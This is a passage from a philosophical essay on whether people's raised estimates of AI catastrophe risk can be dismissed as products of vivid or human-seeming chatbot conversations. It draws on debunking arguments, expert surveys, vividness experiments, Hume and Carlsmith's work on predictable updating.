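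The 50% is arguably too low, because it doesn't take your own conviction into account. Suppose the cues favoured pet therapy and convinced everyone who saw them, while the data alone convinced half of those who didn't. Out of 100 participants, 50 saw the cues and became convinced, and 25 became convinced without them, so a convinced participant has a two in three chance of having seen the cues. The figure stays at 50% only if the data alone would have convinced everyone, in which case the cues made no difference to what anyone concluded.

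Much of what critics say about AI alarm shows that bias is possible but not how likely it is. Ng's letter, for example, describes several ways people come to exaggerate. A reader probably knew already that these influences exist, and she doesn't learn from the letter how likely it is that one of them has distorted her own estimate.

Vavova answers the puzzle with her Good Independent Reason Principle. If someone has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must adjust her confidence in it accordingly, as far as she can. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, overconfident or unreliable. The reason must be independent of the claim itself and of her evidence and arguments for it, which rules out the reply that she was lucky. Depending on the details, she may need to raise her confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, because nobody can correct for an influence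 without knowing how it worked.

Vavova thinks the principle requires Cohen to revise his belief. He had picked Oxford more or less on a whim and considered the two schools equally good, so he had no independent reason to think that Harvard's students were the ones who were wrong. If W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction at Harvard, had been hugely charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, a bore, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that charisma had swayed Harvard's students. Ng would likewise have a stronger case against Hinton if there were evidence that people who talk to chatbots misjudge the danger more often than people who don't.

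Suppose the woman learns from a good study that half of those who chat with a model overrate it. This finding is independent of her arguments about AI, so she has to take it into account. How she should respond depends on facts about the other half.

If the other half judge the model correctly, she should lower her estimate. Suppose that 15% is right if she judged the model correctly, and that if she overrated it, she would otherwise have reached only 7%. Giving each possibility a 50% chance, she should settle on about 11%. If the other half *underrate* the model, and this lowers their estimates by as much as overrating raises the others', the errors cancel on average. She then has no reason to change her estimate, though she should be less sure of it. (Both answers change if the size of her own rise suggests which half she is in, as your conviction does in Primed.) The study could even be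 a reason to raise her estimate, if she had heard that chatbots fool everybody and had already cut it from 15% to 6% as a result. On learning that they fool only half of their users, she should go part of the way back.

This application has another gap, because people can overrate a model without overrating the danger. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wiser than it is may trust it more and fear it less.

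### Beliefs about the future

Korman and Locke instead ask whether a person can still reasonably think that her belief is connected to the facts in the right way. In one example, Nysha reads that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the book's author had no contact with the country, even indirectly, and was making things up. She should drop the belief, and a natural explanation is that the facts about Namibia's butterflies have nothing to do with why she holds it.

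Every forecast would fail the simplest version of the test, under which a belief loses its support whenever the person who holds it can't reasonably think that the fact she believes in helps explain her belief. A future event can't cause a present belief, so this version would discredit the expectation of no catastrophe as much as the woman's estimate.

Korman and Locke discuss several ways to repair the test. One is to require only that some fact from the same domain, or subject area, explains the belief. Our expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow passes, because facts about past sunrises explain it. But every belief belongs to many domains. If the domain is AI, the woman passes easily, because the fact that a chatbot sounded human helps explain her alarm. If the domain is future catastrophes, no fact in it explains her alarm, so she fails, and so does everyone else who forecasts such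 catastrophes.

Another repair is to look for something that explains both the belief and the fact. The growing abilities of language models might have caused the woman's alarm and might also lead to a catastrophe. Korman and Locke answer with the case of Jack, who hears that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and automatically believes that there is a streak in the chamber. The proton has caused both the streak and Jack's belief. Jack then learns that this habit was implanted in his brain by a mad neuroscientist who knew no physics and just liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". He should no longer trust the belief. The woman may be in a similar position. Even if more capable models do sound more human, she is reasoning no better than Jack if she responds only to the sound and has no grounds for treating it as a sign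 of capability.

In the version that Korman and Locke finally settle on, a belief loses its support if the person can't reasonably think that the facts she treats as reasons support it, given everything else she ought to accept. Ordinary forecasts pass this test because past sunrises, for example, do support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Nysha's belief fails because she knows that the author made up what the book says, so the book doesn't support her belief.

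So we need to know what the woman treated as her reason for raising her estimate. It may have been that the chat felt like talking to a person. If she ought to accept that fluent text would give her this feeling regardless of the danger, then the feeling doesn't support a higher estimate, and she should return to her earlier one. But if her reason was that the model solved a problem she had invented on the spot, the psychological story doesn't show that her reason is bad.

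Korman and Locke consider the complaint that their test is trivial because its results depend on further questions about which facts support which beliefs. They reply that one should expect this, and I think the AI case supports their reply.

To debunk the woman's estimate, a critic has to discuss the evidence for it, at least enough to show why her reasons don't support the estimate.

### Three objections to debunking

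The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that good evidence stays good, whatever caused someone to accept it. As Vavova presents his view, someone whose upbringing inclined her towards what her evidence supports can count that as luck. Likewise, how Hinton came to his argument about digital networks doesn't weaken it.

This is right about the argument, but the person judging the argument can still make mistakes. Vavova points out that if you learned a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief. Dworkin could answer that the hypnotised person never had good evidence. Primed is a harder case for him. If you were in the group that saw no cues, you read the data correctly and your evidence is as good as it was before. But you don't know which group you were in, so it would be reckless to ignore the email.

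A related defence is that the same evidence may allow more than one reasonable response. This is plausible for AI risk, where 5% and 15% might both be reasonable estimates. If so, the woman may not care that she would have stayed at 5% without the chat. Vavova replies that a person can still violate her own standards. If the woman normally refuses to change an estimate because of a feeling, and the chat led her to do so, she was unreasonable by her own standards, even if other people could reasonably believe 15%.

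Another objection is that every belief has irrelevant causes. Srinivasan observes that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because she exists, has the concepts of Paris and France, and learned the fact from someone. If accidents like these discredited a belief, nobody would know anything, including the psychology that the debunker relies on. White suspects that debunkers assume a person must have independent reason to think that she is *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand for all her beliefs at once, because she would have nothing left to reason from.

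Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it applies only when someone has independent reason to think that she *is* mistaken. Srinivasan's schooling gives her no such reason, but the email in Primed provides one. The objection therefore works against a critic who says only that the woman would never have believed this without ChatGPT, but not against one who has evidence that using ChatGPT leads people to mistaken beliefs. A critic also can't use the premise about independent support to make the woman prove her reliability from scratch. She needs other support for the 15% estimate only after he has given her a good reason to distrust the effect of the chat.

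The last objection is that debunking undermines itself. In the blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms*, Chappell (2015) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument against the view that moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks. In his reconstruction, the argument relies on a principle much like the one used against the woman. The principle is that you should give up a belief if you learn that its causes are insensitive to the truth and you have no independent grounds for expecting it to track the truth. Chappell then argues that, by the principle's own standard, nobody should believe it. It is an abstract philosophical claim that people can coherently deny, and its truth has no effect on the world, so its truth can't be what leads anyone to believe it.

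Srinivasan raises a similar difficulty. Debunkers need premises about evidence, explanation and luck, and philosophers disagree about these, presumably in part because of their different backgrounds. But she warns against dismissing debunkers too quickly. Their conclusion may be true even if they can't consistently argue for it, and they may have shown that our own standards count against our beliefs.

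A reader of Chappell's post replied with a story about a man he once met, who said he had seen in a vision that the world was about to end. The reader imagined the man insisting that all the methamphetamine he had taken was irrelevant to whether the vision was true. Chappell conceded that this sounded awkward, but he still held that the drug is "neither here nor there", because we should think it very improbable that the world will end tomorrow, and such a vision isn't good evidence that it will.

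The low starting probability is the main reason for doubt here, as it was with the CIA wiretap in Boudry's example. But visions are poor evidence partly because of their causes, since drugs and fevers can produce them whether or not the world is about to end.

Chappell's objection is much weaker against the debunking of a particular risk estimate than against Street's argument. He is concerned with facts that have no effects, whereas the abilities of AI systems have many, including on the people who use them. Researchers can compare people's impressions of a chatbot with what it can do. A critic who relies on such a comparison needs evidence that the chats had the effect he attributes to them, but he doesn't need a theory that applies to all beliefs, just as Charlotte's teacher didn't need one to warn her about the light.

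## Whether vividness or anthropomorphism moved the estimates

The first premise of the debunking argument is that someone's estimate rose because a chat was vivid or felt human. Critics usually support this causal claim with little more than the fact that people became frightened after ChatGPT appeared.

### Why the timing proves little

A lot else happened in the same months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed researchers in the autumn of 2023, lists events from the preceding year, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in the US, the UK and the EU. A researcher who became more worried that year might have been reacting to a chat, a published test result or a colleague's warning, and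 we can't tell which from the date alone.

Some researchers may also have been hearing the arguments for the first time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. ChatGPT's fame may have led these experts to read about the danger, and the arguments they read may have persuaded them.

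Polls of the public have the same problem. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 poll saw a moderate risk. The poll followed a run of warnings from people in the industry, so we can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of using AI products.

### What happened to researchers' estimates

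If chats with ChatGPT frightened experts in general, their estimates should have been higher after its release than before. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and two of them allow this comparison. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the next survey ran about a year after it.

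Both surveys asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% both times. The surveys also included a version of the question about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10% both times.

The surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group put the chance of it at 50%. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and not every respondent answered every question.

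| Survey conducted | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (different question) |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It is the median probability researchers gave that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, so it is only roughly comparable with the figures from later years. Still, researchers were giving estimates of this size years before ChatGPT was released.

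Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six, so they were certainly responding to something. Their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. But researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so those forecasts couldn't have moved 13 years earlier. A critic who cites the smaller shift as a sign that the change was a general impression and not a detailed reassessment would have to allow for that limit.

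The date moved a lot while the probability of extinction did not. These results are consistent because the extinction question has no deadline, so a researcher could think that the same danger was coming sooner. But a probability for a fixed period can rise just because the expected date moves closer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a woman thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within the decade and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ignoring any delay between the two, her risk estimate for the decade is 1%. If she comes to think that the chance of arrival is 40%, her estimate rises to 4%, even though she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before. Some of the increases that critics attribute to fear may have happened only because people expect the technology sooner.

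The median estimate among published researchers did not change, which counts against the claim that "the experts" became alarmed after trying ChatGPT. There was no general rise for vividness or anthropomorphism to explain, or for anyone to cite as evidence of danger.

A stable median reveals very little about how individuals' estimates changed. If five researchers give estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the last two rise to 30% and 60%, the median is still 5%, although the mean rises from 7.6% to 19.6%. AI Impacts also draws a new sample each time, so individual increases and decreases could have cancelled out. These results are compatible with the reversals that Hinton and Hofstadter described.

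AI Impacts published its most recent survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median as 10%, double the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other once slightly more than half of them say 10% or above. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the wording. In the later survey, 51% did across three wordings combined.

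The answers also still vary widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the December 2024 estimates were at 1% or below and a quarter were at 25% or above. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

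If the later rise is real, its timing doesn't fit the idea that the shock of a first conversation with a chatbot caused it. By the autumn of 2023, researchers had been able to use ChatGPT for most of a year, and the median estimate had not moved. The models of 2024 may have made a stronger impression, but they were also more capable, so it is again hard to tell whether the impression or the evidence of capability raised the estimates. Some of the change may also come from newcomers to the field, since the 2024 sample consisted of people who had published in 2023.

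### Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't

A more direct check is to compare people who talk to chatbots with people who don't. On the whole, chatbot users seem less worried. In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users viewed both generative AI's abilities and its impact negatively, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive about both. The paper also cites earlier work in which more frequent users trusted the technology more and saw less risk in it.

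This is weak evidence against a simple version of the critics' explanation. Only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and some of them may not use AI because they already disliked it. An opinion about AI's general impact also differs from an estimate of the chance of extinction, since someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may still expect its successors to be very dangerous.

The link with education is similarly ambiguous. About 40% of the students in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. They may have learned something in class that worried them, or students who were already worried may have been more likely to take it.

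Self-selection of this kind can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The Harvard survey also differed in other ways, including its altered question and broad answer bands, but the people who attended were plainly not a random sample of any population. A comparison of people who sought out GPT-4 in March 2023 with people who didn't could be biased in the same way.

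Studying the same people before and after they use a chatbot avoids part of this problem. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a pilot study in which about 20 students had a lesson that involved working with ChatGPT. Afterwards, they felt less "realistic threat" from AI, a psychologists' term for threats to things like jobs and safety. They also said the exchange felt more like dealing with a machine than with a person. The group was tiny, and a lesson about the limits of AI might reassure students whatever the chat was like.

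People who change their view of a chatbot's answers also don't necessarily change their view of AI in general. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear while people use a chatbot. Afterwards, participants thought the chatbot's responses were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in AI systems stayed largely the same.

### What experiments have tested

Random assignment avoids self-selection by making the people who get the experience and those who don't alike on average. The experiment closest to the critics' claim about anthropomorphism is Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

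The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, also in two versions. The questions covered several topics, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems.

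Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing hypotheses, and found evidence that the human-like wording had little or no immediate effect. A separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, so this result wasn't because opinions can't change in one sitting.

Reading about danger also led that group to use more anthropomorphic language when describing a chatbot. Reading anthropomorphic language, however, hardly changed opinions in this experiment. This matters for the charge against Hinton and Hofstadter, because critics tend to treat talk of machines "thinking" and "understanding" as a sign of what caused the alarm. When a frightened person describes AI in human terms, the description may result from the fear rather than cause it.

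The experiment is clearly a limited test of the first premise. Reading that a model "thinks" is a much weaker experience than having it explain your own joke back to you, and Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure could have an effect. They also measured how much people agreed with statements, not what probabilities they assigned. And the articles about catastrophe contained both arguments and frightening language, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changed people's answers.

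Researchers can assign live chats at random. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a study of 601 people in four conditions, one of which included eight exchanges with a chatbot. However, the study examined how people make choices when they think an AI has predicted them, not the danger from AI. None of these experiments measures how a live conversation affects a stated probability of catastrophe.

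An experiment to test whether vividness or anthropomorphism moved the estimates would need at least four groups. People in the first would question a model freely. Each person in the second would retype the questions of someone in the first and watch the same answers appear. The third group would read those conversations as transcripts, and the fourth would read a dry description of what the model had managed to do. Everyone would state a probability of catastrophe by a given date before the task, just after it, and again some weeks later.

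The second and third groups get the same information, so a difference between their estimates would suggest that the vividness of a live exchange affects them. A difference between the first and second groups would show the effect of choosing one's own questions, which critics shouldn't count as vividness. To test anthropomorphism, the researchers could remove the "I" and the friendly tone from half the answers in each group. If estimates vary about as widely as those of the AI researchers, with a standard deviation of perhaps 20 percentage points, each group would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two groups.

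Even this experiment would come too late to establish what happened in early 2023. Most people who could take part have used chatbots for years, so they can't have a first conversation with one again. The nearest substitute would be a demonstration of an ability they haven't seen before.

### Why people's own accounts don't settle it

Without such an experiment, both sides rely on what people say changed their minds. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a reason to be cautious about such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

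Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly influence someone. A scientist thinks that scientists respond to arguments, so he is likely to cite an argument when he explains why he changed his mind. This gives a critic some reason not to treat Hinton's account of analog hardware as conclusive evidence of what changed his views.

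The critic has just as much reason to doubt reports that a chat changed someone's mind. An astonishing conversation is easy to remember and seems likely to change a person's mind, so people may credit it for a change that came from months of reading. A critic who accepts Hinton's report that his unease grew as he used ChatGPT needs some further reason to dismiss what he says about the hardware.

Choosing stockings is very different from estimating a risk. The shoppers chose in moments and had no real reasons to report, whereas someone who has worked through an argument can usually say what the argument was. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people's reports can be accurate when the true cause is obvious and plausible. But people are badly placed to know how much each influence contributed, and the debunking argument depends on that. In *Safety Nudges*, 27 of 45 participants described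 becoming more cautious or less trusting towards chatbot responses. They may well be right, but their reports are weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

Someone who wants to know how a new model affects her own estimate could record it before she first uses the model, immediately afterwards, and again after reading the published test results. She would then know when her estimate changed and by how much, though she still couldn't be certain why.

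## When a vivid experience is a reason to change an estimate

Suppose a woman keeps a record of this kind, except that she reads the published test results before she tries the new model. On the evening she first uses it, her estimate rises from 5% to 15% (the numbers are invented). The model did roughly what the test results had led her to expect, but seeing it in person struck her much harder than reading about it. The vividness of the evening may have caused the rise, as a critic urging her to reverse it would say, but it doesn't follow that 5% was the better estimate.

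Vividness, meaning concreteness, nearness and emotional force, can vary while the facts stay the same. One person might read in a table that a model passed a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, while another watches the answers fill the screen. If they end up knowing the same things, they have the same evidence about AI. The excitement of watching has a likelihood ratio of about one, because the demonstration would have been just as gripping whether or not a catastrophe was coming. (Someone who watches will usually notice details that the table left out. Those may well be evidence, but they would also be evidence in a dull report.)

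### Hume's drunkard

The philosopher David Hume discussed vividness in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He called an influence "unphilosophical" when it changes how strongly people believe something but philosophers don't accept it as a good reason. One such influence is recency, which makes people find an argument from experience more convincing while the experience is fresh. Philosophers object that the same argument can't be stronger today than it will be in a month. Hume replied that recency affects people's beliefs despite this objection.

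Hume's example is a drunkard who has seen his companion die from drinking. For some time the man dreads a similar death. Then the memory fades, "his former security returns", and the danger seems less real to him. Hume never says that the fear was exaggerated, and the man may have been in more danger than he had ever admitted. His companion's death was also evidence, if only a little, of what drink could do to him. Nothing happened later to cancel that evidence, so he had less reason to feel safe again than he'd had to become afraid.

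Hume also observed that people find a conclusion more convincing when they reach it in one step than through a long chain of argument, even if every link is certain. Arguments that AI is dangerous, such as Hinton's about subgoals and control, are long chains. Such an argument might feel weak even if it were sound, while a conversation with a machine makes an immediate impression. But a long argument can also be weak. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, there is only a 33% chance that all five are true. Someone who finds the argument unconvincing can't tell from the feeling alone whether she is noticing the uncertain steps or just losing interest.

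On Hume's theory, to believe something about the world is to have a forceful and lively idea of it. He therefore couldn't reject an influence merely because it makes an idea livelier. As the philosopher G. J. Mattey points out in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the respectable and disreputable kinds of probability have a common origin in this theory. Hume's remedy was to reflect on causes in general. If an effect can occur without some circumstance, that circumstance is not part of its cause, however often the two appear together. The woman could apply this by asking which features of her evening would have to be present for AI to be dangerous. AI could be dangerous without her being astonished, though perhaps not without the skill the model showed.

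### What psychologists found in experiments

Psychologists have had trouble showing that vivid information has more influence on people, though the effect seems obvious. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, 2016). Kisielius and Sternthal noted in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness often has no effect on attitudes and sometimes makes them less favourable.

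Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson suggested in 1988 that the vividness effect might be an illusion. In their two experiments, people rated the vivid message as more persuasive, but it changed attitudes no more than the dull one. A critic who finds it obvious that a striking chat swayed Hinton may be making a similar mistake.

Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a more or less vivid version of a message. On average, vividness moved attitudes toward the message by 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and intentions to act by 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56). An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the more vivid version agreed with the message more than did about 62% of those who saw the less vivid one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

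The true average is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the two effects shrank by almost half, to 0.17 and 0.22, though they remained statistically significant and the researchers describe their findings as unchanged. They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without means and standard deviations, and those experiments are the most likely to have found little or no effect. Their test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, narrowly missed significance. They took this as reassurance, although their plots of the results were lopsided in the way such bias would produce.

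The results also varied widely. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the colourful details distracted them from the argument. In another, on a health risk, a personal testimonial affected people's intentions far more than statistics did. The effect on attitudes was weaker for unpleasant topics, such as disease, than for pleasant ones, which counts slightly against the critics of AI alarm.

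These findings are only indirect evidence of how a chat affects a risk estimate. The experiments mostly used advertisements and health messages, and Blondé and Girandola looked at attitudes and intentions, not probabilities. As a rough guide, suppose risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Effects of 0.17 to 0.31 would then be about three to six points. That might explain part of the rise in the woman's estimate from 5% to 15%. It would not explain a rise from almost nothing to 50%, unless a live conversation is much more powerful than a vivid advertisement. That is possible, but the critic would need evidence for it.

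### Surprised by something expected

Joe Carlsmith's reaction to the new models is a better test of the vividness charge than Hinton's or Hofstadter's. Hinton and Hofstadter had expected much slower progress, so their estimates should have risen however they had learned about the new models' abilities. But Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes becoming more worried by progress he had expected.

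Carlsmith first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. He later took the argument seriously and worked on the subject for years, but the danger never felt real to him. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but he had nothing to picture for AI. He once asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing them, and the colleague said "whirling knives". At the time, Carlsmith thought his lack of fear might be a sign that the argument was wrong, since gut feelings can be more accurate than explicit reasoning.

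Carlsmith had followed the research and expected language models to improve quickly, but he still felt alarmed when he first used one of the new models. He thinks he had no reason to change his explicit beliefs much, because he already had the information, even though his gut feelings hadn't reflected it.

Carlsmith had a similar reaction to a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. When he looked at the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a computer simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it. He wondered whether the paper had affected him only because it was "cute and human-like". Hume thought that superfluous features like these could carry the imagination away.

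These are mostly reports about feelings. Carlsmith writes that he has become more worried at a gut level, but he doesn't give probabilities from before and after his first session with a new model. If only his feelings changed, there is no higher estimate for a critic to debunk. The question of debunking arises when someone changes their estimate because of such a feeling.

### Why expected news should already be in the estimate

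A rational person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. But there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is 99%, which is her current credence. If she expected her credence to rise *on average*, she should have raised it already.

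His main example concerns GPT-6, which was still a distant prospect in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart". She thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, her estimate should rise to 50%.

Now suppose that GPT-6 is too far in the future to frighten her. She still gives it an 80% chance of being scary smart, but she puts the chance of catastrophe at only 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as scary smart as she expected, and she now says 50%. By her own earlier figures, this news should have raised her estimate only from 18% to 20%, so the other 30 points came from something else.

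Carlsmith shows with a bet how this could cost her money. While she is still at 18%, she agrees that if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. This seems a good deal, because she thinks the ticket would be worth only $20 in that case. When the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50 and still has to sell it for $30. If she then bought it back at what she now considers a fair price, she would lose $20 whether or not the catastrophe happened. (We have to imagine that somebody could collect.)

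The same reasoning leads to Carlsmith's rule that you should never give more than a 1 in x chance to your credence rising x-fold. Suppose someone at 5% thinks she may end up at 50%. Even if her credence would otherwise fall to zero, her average future credence is 50% multiplied by the chance of the rise. That average must equal 5%, so the chance can be at most one in ten. The woman who went from 18% to 50% broke this rule. Her credence rose by a factor of about 2.8, so she should have given such a rise at most a 36% chance, but she gave an 80% chance to the event that caused it.

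The rule is especially demanding for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith cites an estimate of one in five million from David Thorstad, who later called even this too generous and doubts that such estimates make good methodological sense. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. A sceptic might refuse to go above one in a thousand until the argument appears in a leading scientific journal. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, and that this would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The rule applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

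Someone with a low estimate can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall two miles ahead. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall, and a 10% chance that it will kill you if it is there, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe should become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points. To jump to 50%, you would need further evidence that the waterfall is big.

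### Which of the two estimates is wrong

A large jump on expected news therefore shows that something went wrong, but not when. Perhaps the woman who went from 18% to 50% was too frightened when she met GPT-6, or perhaps she had never taken it seriously enough. She would have been consistent if she had said 42% from the beginning, or if she had stayed calm and said 20% at the end.

Carlsmith thinks his own mistake was the low figure. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. If the catastrophe requires such systems, these figures imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once the systems exist. Carlsmith worked this out and found that he didn't believe it, because when he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared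 than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate, probably before ChatGPT came out, in which case the vividness of a chat with it can't have been the cause.

However, this argument relies on a fear that Carlsmith expected to feel, and such a fear may be a bad guide. He raises this problem himself. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. Hume describes a similar case, in which a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles even though he knows that the iron will hold. Hume thought that the man's fear makes the idea of falling livelier, which in turn makes him more afraid, so his fear can keep growing without any new evidence.

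We can be confident that the passenger's later estimate is the mistaken one because we know how rarely planes crash, and boarding one doesn't change that. Nobody has comparable figures for advanced AI. A critic who compares AI alarm to a phobia therefore assumes that the earlier, calmer estimate was about right, which is what he needs to show. Vavova's principle also requires independent reason to think the later estimate is mistaken.

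On the other side, Carlsmith gives the example of a soldier, whom he trusts "to know what a casualty means" even though a journalist may have the accurate casualty count. He calls this knowledge "realization" and says it is "an art distinct from belief". Everyone believes that they will die, for instance, but a patient looking at his own scans may realize it for the first time. If people are slow to realize things at a gut level, feeling calm about a distant danger is weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith quotes Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

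But the soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a casualty is, and you would still ask the journalist how many there have been. The patient's credence that he will die someday was already close to 100%, and realizing it changes what he does with his time. He also learns from the scans roughly when he will die, which is ordinary new information. If using a new model is like this, it may give someone good reason to care more about a catastrophe, or to do more to prevent one, without giving her any reason to think it more likely.

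Some probability estimates depend on realizing what a situation would be like. A new recruit asked how likely he is to run away under fire might say 5%, because being under fire is only a phrase to him. After his first battle he might say 40%, and he would probably be closer to the truth even though he has seen no statistics. Carlsmith's 5% may have been like the recruit's first estimate. When he wrote down a probability for what would happen after people built machines much cleverer than themselves, he had no clear idea of what living with such machines would involve.

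The recruit has a stronger reason to revise his estimate than the woman who tried the new model, because he has been under fire. She has spent an evening with a chatbot that may or may not resemble the systems that could cause a catastrophe. She understands better what today's models are like, but she still has to work out how much she can infer from that about later ones.

Carlsmith admits that trusting the later self is a judgement call, but he generally does so because his future self will have "a lot more data". That is a good reason when the data are new, but the woman had already read the test results, and the model did what they had led her to expect. Carlsmith also answers the suspicion that he trusts his gut only when it supports his view. He accepts that if he turns out to be less scared when he meets advanced AI, he should take this as evidence that he is too scared now.

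But if the woman is told to trust her later self, she still has to decide which later self to trust. She might be at 15% on the first evening and back at 5% a year later, like the drunkard, without having learned anything in between. Carlsmith notes that people get used to things fast. They see a machine do something they once expected to find frightening, notice that they are still in the same flat with the same back pain, and decide that it can't have been the frightening thing after all.

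### People who have never worked out their conditional estimates

Most people don't have a definite credence for each way the future might go, though the charge of inconsistency assumes they do. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which someone demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, then correct it to one in 10^40. By the 1 in x rule, you should have thought such a large change almost impossible. But you made it because you had never thought about the question before, not because you mishandled any evidence.

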